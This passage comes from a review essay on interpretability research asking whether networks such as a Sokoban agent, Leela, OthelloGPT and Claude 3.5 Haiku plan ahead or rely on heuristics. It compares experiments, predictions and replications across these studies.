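Training the models to predict several tokens at once usually worked better still, even on the trees, so this training has benefits beyond removing the cheat. On one set of logic puzzles, in which a model must find values that satisfy many conditions at once, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when the model learned to predict seven tokens at a time. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on mazes and Sudoku from a related method, in which the model works through several future tokens internally before it writes one.

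None of this applies to the two game-playing networks. During training, the Sokoban agent had to continue from its own mistakes. Leela is given a position without any part of the winning line.

### Arithmetic, Othello and Go

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a mechanism very close to the sum of rules above in four language models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They gave the models problems such as "226 – 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that mattered. In Llama 3 8B, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance when they replaced all other activations with averages. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to get the answers right.

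Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes those answers more likely. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to such rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the problems the rule covered and by less on other problems, as the classification predicted.

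Llama's mistakes also look like what a collection of rules would produce. On average, more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules' total support for the correct answer was slightly lower. In Pythia, another of the models, the rules were already the main mechanism at the earliest training stage the researchers examined.

There are two reasons for caution. The researchers chose the rule categories themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if it overlapped enough with a category. Llama also reads "226" as a single token, which makes it harder for the model to learn the digit-by-digit method that children use.

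OthelloGPT, a 25-million-parameter transformer, learned to predict legal moves from lists of random moves in the board game Othello. Probes can recover the whole board from its activations, and editing those activations changes which moves it treats as legal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors, describes many local rules rather than the compact procedure for updating the board that these results could suggest. One neuron, for example, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies only to that part of the board, and later layers correct it when it is wrong.

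Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Neurons in just three layers detected 75% of these patterns with an F1 score above 99%. The researchers' best guess is that the network is a collection of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. One commenter suggested that local rules may be close to the best a transformer can do, because by the time it has worked out the board after one move, it is too late to use the result when working out the board after the next.

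Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. This result is consistent with the local-rules explanation, because many imperfect rules can together produce an accurate board.

Neither arithmetic of this kind nor predicting legal moves requires planning. Go provides a closer comparison, because people judge a "ladder" by looking ahead. The attacker threatens to capture at every move, and the defender keeps extending in a diagonal staircase until the stones reach the edge of the board and are captured. A defending stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, lets them escape.

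In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Haoxing Du (2023) studied how the Go program Leela Zero, which is separate from the chess engine, judges ladders without search. Across 50 pairs of boards, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a ladder breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then copied activations from the boards with a breaker into runs on the boards without one. Copying one of the 256 channels in only the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the difference in log probability. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%.

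The network seems to evaluate the ladder almost as soon as information about the breaker can reach it across the board. Five layers leave little room to play out a sequence that can take well over a dozen moves. The channel also looked almost the same after Du eliminated the ladder by moving a stone, so it probably encodes something about the current arrangement of the stones. The network was much less accurate on ladders with unusually short or long starting shapes, which Du attributes to their rarity in real games.

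The mechanism is most naturally read as a shortcut, which would let the network get the result of a long forced sequence without representing the moves in between. Du does not describe it as a heuristic, though, and how the channel forms is still mostly unexplained.

Recent work also suggests that language models look only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes probes that predict later tokens while a model writes out its reasoning. The probes' top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The probes predicted further ahead on tasks whose written solutions follow a regular pattern, but a probe can succeed on those tasks even if the model has no plan.

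### Experiments that separate the two accounts

A large enough set of heuristics could imitate almost any behaviour, so the rival account is testable only if its supporters specify which present features the rules use, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Without such a list, researchers can still look for results that would be surprising if the network were using heuristics.

Researchers can disturb a network's representation of a later step while keeping the input the same. This should not affect rules that depend only on present features, although in practice the same activations may hold information about both the present and the later step. In the chess network Leela, for instance, the activations on the square h4 also encode what is on that square now.

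Extra computation should help a planner more than it would help a fixed set of rules, and a planner should replace a step that is blocked.

Failures on unfamiliar inputs are harder to interpret. Rules fitted to common cases should fail on rare ones, as Leela Zero does on unusual ladders, but a planner can also fail, as the Sokoban network did on very large boards. One general adjustment to the Sokoban network's kernels fixed its failure, which suggests that missing rules were not the cause, since each missing rule would need its own fix.

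| Test | Sokoban agent | Leela (chess) | Language models writing couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a later step but not the input | Passes: it follows a route written into its memory. | Passes in many puzzles: cutting a link from a later move's square makes the right move less likely. | Haiku passes. Gemma-3-27B passes for the rhyme itself. |
| Extra computation | Passes: it solves more levels after waiting. | No clear test: it makes a single pass of fixed length. | The rhyme studies did not test this. |
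| Unfamiliar inputs | Passes with extra boxes, but needs repair on very large boards. | Solves new puzzles, which is weak evidence. | Write new couplets, which is weak evidence. |
| A blocked path | Passes: it finds a way around new walls. | Partial: disturbing one line often favours the other. | Partial: Haiku turns to "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". |

The case against heuristics is therefore much stronger for the Sokoban agent than for the other networks. Leela Zero's ladder mechanism would do poorly on the same tests. Du's patching changed the network's output, but the evidence suggests it did so by changing a record of stones already on the board.

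### Networks that do both

A network can also plan and use heuristics on the same input. Sandmann and colleagues give an example in which Leela finds a mate in two. Its preferred move is a queen move at first, then a capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice ranks first only at the output. In other puzzles, a solution supported by look-ahead appears first, and a late preference for safe play overrides it.

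Language models show a similar mixture when they choose between "an" and the default, "a". Hanna and Ameisen found that when a model correctly chose "an", more of the influence on its output passed through the features for the coming noun than when it failed. For "a", the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. If planning matters mostly where simpler rules fail, its measured importance will depend heavily on which examples researchers choose.

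The size of the Sokoban agent's rules cannot settle whether it plans. A sceptic might call the agent a collection of local rules, because each of its kernels covers only a square and its neighbours, which is no wider than the rule in OthelloGPT about A4. But conventional planning programs also consist of small local steps. Breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest route through a maze, repeatedly marks the neighbours of squares it has already marked.

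More importantly, the Sokoban kernels work on their own earlier results, so a few of them can build a route of many steps. The values they pass along also represent pushes the agent has yet to make, which a heuristic would not represent. A precise enough set of local rules can therefore be a planning algorithm, as it is in the Sokoban network.

The network applies the same kernel to every square, but this matters little in deciding whether it plans. Its convolutional design forces it to share rules across squares, and a network that had learned a separate extension rule for each square could plan just as well.

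Leela is harder to classify as using either look-ahead or heuristics. It can repeat a rule within a single forward pass only if it has learned that rule separately in more than one layer. Its specialised attention heads could be carrying information about a later move that the network predicts it will make, or they could be checking for conditions that usually make a combination work.

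## What researchers expected, and which findings were predicted

How much a result proves depends partly on whether researchers predicted it or explained it afterwards. Hundreds of features are active at a token in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a researcher who reads through them after seeing the finished line has a good chance of finding one that seems related to a later word, even if the model planned nothing. A prediction that names the feature, position and effect can easily be wrong, so it is stronger evidence when it turns out to be correct. An explanation that comes after a result may still be correct, but the result that suggested it cannot also count as a test of it. Researchers can test it on new inputs or by intervening in the network.

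### Early forecasts of learned search

The best-known forecast comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They argue that ordinary training might produce such a system without anyone designing it, especially for tasks where searching generalises better than stored rules. Jenner and colleagues cite this work and suggest that networks like Leela could be a test bed for studying the risks of learned optimization.

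Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that networks *might* learn to search was not strictly an advance prediction. A network that failed to learn this would not have proved them wrong, and Guez and colleagues had published their behavioural evidence from Sokoban a few months earlier.

Their definition also requires more than most later studies have found. The Sokoban network and Leela both represent future moves, but nobody has shown that either compares complete plans by scoring them on an explicit objective. Taufeeque and colleagues call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, but it meets the 2019 definition only if kernels that start and stop routes at targets count as an explicit objective.

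Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that building a search procedure into a system might reduce the benefit of learning one. Leela's complete engine has a tree search, yet its policy network looks ahead without it. However, Leela's training rewards the network for matching the results of a search, which increases the benefit of learning to search.

The question remained controversial after the Leela study. One reply, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, disputes that the network searches. Jenner and colleagues had claimed only that Leela looks ahead along one line of play and had not tested for search, so Leela could look ahead even if the reply is right.

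### Anthropic's surprise

The Haiku result contradicted Lindsey and colleagues' initial expectation that the model would improvise. Anthropic put this more strongly in its post for general readers, writing that the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". Billy Perrigo reported in the TIME article *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that the researchers thought Claude would look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

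Joshua Batson, a senior member of the team, said in *Inside the Mind of an AI Model* (2025), an episode of Pushkin's podcast *What's Your Problem?*, that the expectation came from how Haiku adds two numbers. One path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit. Batson guessed that a couplet would work similarly, with one path handling the meaning of the line and another the rhyme. A colleague then looked into it, and Batson learned he had been "completely wrong about what was going on." He thought he might have underestimated Haiku because it was not Anthropic's most capable model.

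All of these accounts date from after the experiment. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally preregister their hypotheses (publicly record them before the tests) or make a blinded comparison. People may also remember their earlier expectations as firmer than they were, because a surprising result makes a better story. Still, researchers who expect improvisation are less likely to read a plan into ambiguous features, which makes the finding slightly more credible.

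Their expectation does not rule out selection bias. Lindsey and colleagues published the cases their method could explain, and the method may suit some kinds of plan better than others. A reader of Anthropic's post on the forum LessWrong suggested that sparse features work well for a discrete choice, such as ending a line in "rabbit", and less well for a gradual impression of what a text is about. If so, the method would tend to find single-word plans and miss vaguer ones.

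Batson was also surprised in the opposite direction. He had expected language models to need very good reasoning, but the more he looked inside them, the more their work looked like pattern recognition, which gave him "a lot of respect for the power of heuristics".

### Readers who expected planning

Some readers were surprised that the researchers had not expected planning. One LessWrong commenter found this "shocking", arguing that language models since at least GPT-2 had written verse so well that they must have been looking at least a handful of tokens ahead to choose their rhymes.

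A member of the team replied that the team had not doubted planning in general. They had considered several hypotheses, and planning in poetry was not obviously the best one until they saw the evidence. This is a milder account than saying they set out to show that the model did not plan.

Later work on open models weakens the reader's argument. The late look back in Qwen-3 14B may count as preparing a few tokens ahead, but that is quite different from representing "rabbit" before the line begins. Gemma-2-2B can also rhyme, although two groups found no early plan in it. The reader may have been right that rhyming takes some preparation, but nobody could have inferred Haiku's mechanism from the quality of its verse.

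Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, described a more general expectation in a comment that another reader copied into the same discussion. He and many other researchers had long believed that predicting the next word really well requires much more than the phrase suggests. His example, which the team left out of the paper, was Claude choosing "An" before "astronomer", similar to the "an accountant" example.

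Olah's general expectation was therefore right, but his team's specific expectation about couplets was wrong. In a related defence of exploratory work, Lindsey and colleagues argue that even when the broad outline of a mechanism is unsurprising, researchers have to guess many details before they have a testable hypothesis. Some details, such as the layer or token where a step happens, are easy to find by trying every possibility, but others are much harder to guess.

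### How each study began

The Sokoban agent's behaviour gave researchers a reason to look for a plan years before they looked inside the network. Bush and colleagues based their two concepts on the rules of the game, not on patterns they had noticed in the activations. This is close to an advance prediction, although readers cannot tell from the published paper how many other concepts they tried first. In Mini PacMan, they tried other concepts after the first one failed.

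Taufeeque's group worked the other way round when they studied the weights, labelling the channels first and testing the labels afterwards.

Jenner and colleagues' broader guess, that Leela stores future moves on the squares they involve, was half right. They had made no such guess about the attention head L12H12 before Georgiev noticed it. According to the paper's note on contributions, two of the researchers helped "develop the story for the paper". This is normal, but it is a good reason not to assume that the experiments happened in the order in which the paper presents them.

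The chance discovery led to a prediction that a probe comparing two squares as L12H12 does should be able to find the later move. This could have failed because Leela's attention scores don't depend only on such comparisons. An extra component called smolgen also adds to the scores, based on the whole board. If L12H12 had relied on smolgen to connect the two squares, comparing their activations might have revealed little. The probe worked well, and the researchers found that the comparison part of L12H12 was enough to identify the square of the later move.

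In the Haiku study, the researchers found the case first and tested it afterwards. An experienced researcher can spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one or two hours. This speed makes it easy to generate hypotheses, but also to examine many prompts and keep the most interesting ones. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels in advance and tried to run interventions only after choosing which cases to study. If they had chosen cases by how well the interventions worked, successful interventions would have been much weaker evidence.

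The graph also implied that removing the rhyme but not the meaning should produce a word that fits the meaning and does not rhyme. Perrigo reports that when the researchers suppressed a feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar", which is also an animal but does not rhyme. This is the result one would expect if the rhyme features help to select "rabbit" from a wider set of suitable words.

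### A funding proposal as a record

Maar and colleagues left a public plan that we can compare with their results. Jim Maar described the project in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects. The aim was to provide detailed, quantitative evidence of implicit planning, since Maar considered Anthropic's evidence limited to a single prompt. (This was a little unfair, because Lindsey and colleagues had also injected planned words into 25 other poems.)

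The published study followed much of the plan and departed from it in some revealing ways:

- **Rhymes:** The proposal specified ten rhyme families with 20 prompts each, and the study tested its steering on the same numbers.
- **Models:** The proposal listed 24 models, including two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The study covered 23 models, none larger than 32 billion parameters.
- **Measures:** The proposal included the regeneration test and a measure of how early steering changes the model's predictions. The study used both.
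- **Specific words:** Maar planned to repeat the experiments with particular words as targets instead of rhyme families. The published version of this test covered only two models.
- **Position:** The proposal did not distinguish between steering at the last word and steering at the newline. This distinction later produced the clearest difference between models.

The proposal is most useful for showing that the researchers planned the regeneration test, their main answer to the cue problem, rather than inventing it afterwards to rescue the result.

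The proposal is still much weaker than a preregistration. It set no threshold for success and described no result that would count against planning. The only failure it mentioned was possible rejection by a conference. Maar had already found that steering vectors could change a model's rhymes, so the main experiment was unlikely to fail.

Neel Nanda, who had lightly supervised the project earlier, said it would not be groundbreaking but thought it would be valuable to show that very simple methods could reproduce a result found with "very fancy" ones. Lindsey and colleagues had similarly written that simpler tools might be enough to test a hypothesis once researchers have one. Simpler tools were enough to redirect rhymes, which cost Maar's group only $600 to $800 in computing. Simple steering was less successful at showing that a model had chosen a particular word.

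The table compares the main findings by how researchers reached them.

| Case | Prior hypothesis | How researchers found the component | Intervention | Control | Independent repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban: plans in memory | Two specific concepts for each square | Probes for those concepts | Writing a route into memory | Vectors from untrained probes | A concurrent study of another DRC, with one author in common |
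| Sokoban: path channels | The network stores and extends a plan | Inspecting every channel by hand | Erasing and editing channels | Erasing other channels | None by a separate group; the same group found similar kernels in four more DRCs |
| Leela: square of the third move | Future moves are on the squares they involve | Patching one square at a time | The same patching | The largest effect among other squares | Two later studies, which shared code with the first |
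| Leela: L12H12 | None for this head | Noticed during exploration | Cutting one connection | Cutting the head's other connections | The same two studies |
| Haiku: "rabbit" | Improvisation, which was wrong | An attribution graph | Suppressing or injecting a word | The same change at other tokens | None outside Anthropic for Haiku; mixed results in open models |
| Open models: rhyme sounds | Models plan implicitly | Averaging activations over rhyming lines | Steering towards another rhyme | Unsteered lines and chance rates | Ma and Rui largely agree on the effects but not on whether they are planning |

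The "rabbit" finding was the least expected, but its interventions were more specific than those on Leela. Researchers could choose a new ending for the line Haiku wrote, whereas in Leela they could only make the right move less likely. Predicting a finding and confirming it by intervention are separate strengths, and few of these studies have both.

### Predictions drawn from the mechanisms

Once researchers had described a mechanism, they could use it to make further predictions, which were often correct when they concerned the same network. In Sokoban, both the repair on large boards and the choice of a longer but stronger route supported Taufeeque and colleagues' account. Jenner told Filan in an interview that he suspected Leela sometimes compares lines of play, and *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* later partly supported this.

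Predictions that a mechanism would also appear in other networks were confirmed less often. The Sokoban concepts carried over to other DRCs but not to Mini PacMan. Haiku's plan at the newline has a counterpart in Gemma-3-27B and perhaps Gemma2 9B, but researchers found little sign of one in Qwen3 or Llama. Selective publication may explain part of the difference in success. Researchers choose which predictions to test in a network they already understand, and may not report every failure. Other groups had more reason to publish when they could not find Haiku's mechanism in their own models.

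Jenner and colleagues also suggested that the chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues might look ahead, since it is similar to Leela in design and strength. The later look-ahead studies examined only Leela, so this prediction is still untested.

In the LessWrong discussion, a member of Anthropic's team made two further predictions to illustrate why models probably plan in many contexts besides poetry. One was that models choose between "a" and "an" by first working out the coming noun. Olah had already described this in Claude, so it was a prediction only for other models. Hanna and Ameisen later found such a mechanism in the larger Qwen-3 models.

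The other prediction concerned Python code, where the first line of a function can specify the type of value the function will return, such as a number or text. The model has to write this type before the code that produces the value. Nainani and colleagues' example of a comma that prepares for a later "1" is similar, but that plan covers only eight tokens, whereas a return type may depend on the whole function. Researchers could test the prediction by changing the model's representation of the return value before it writes the type. If the model plans the function, both the type and the code that follows should change to match.
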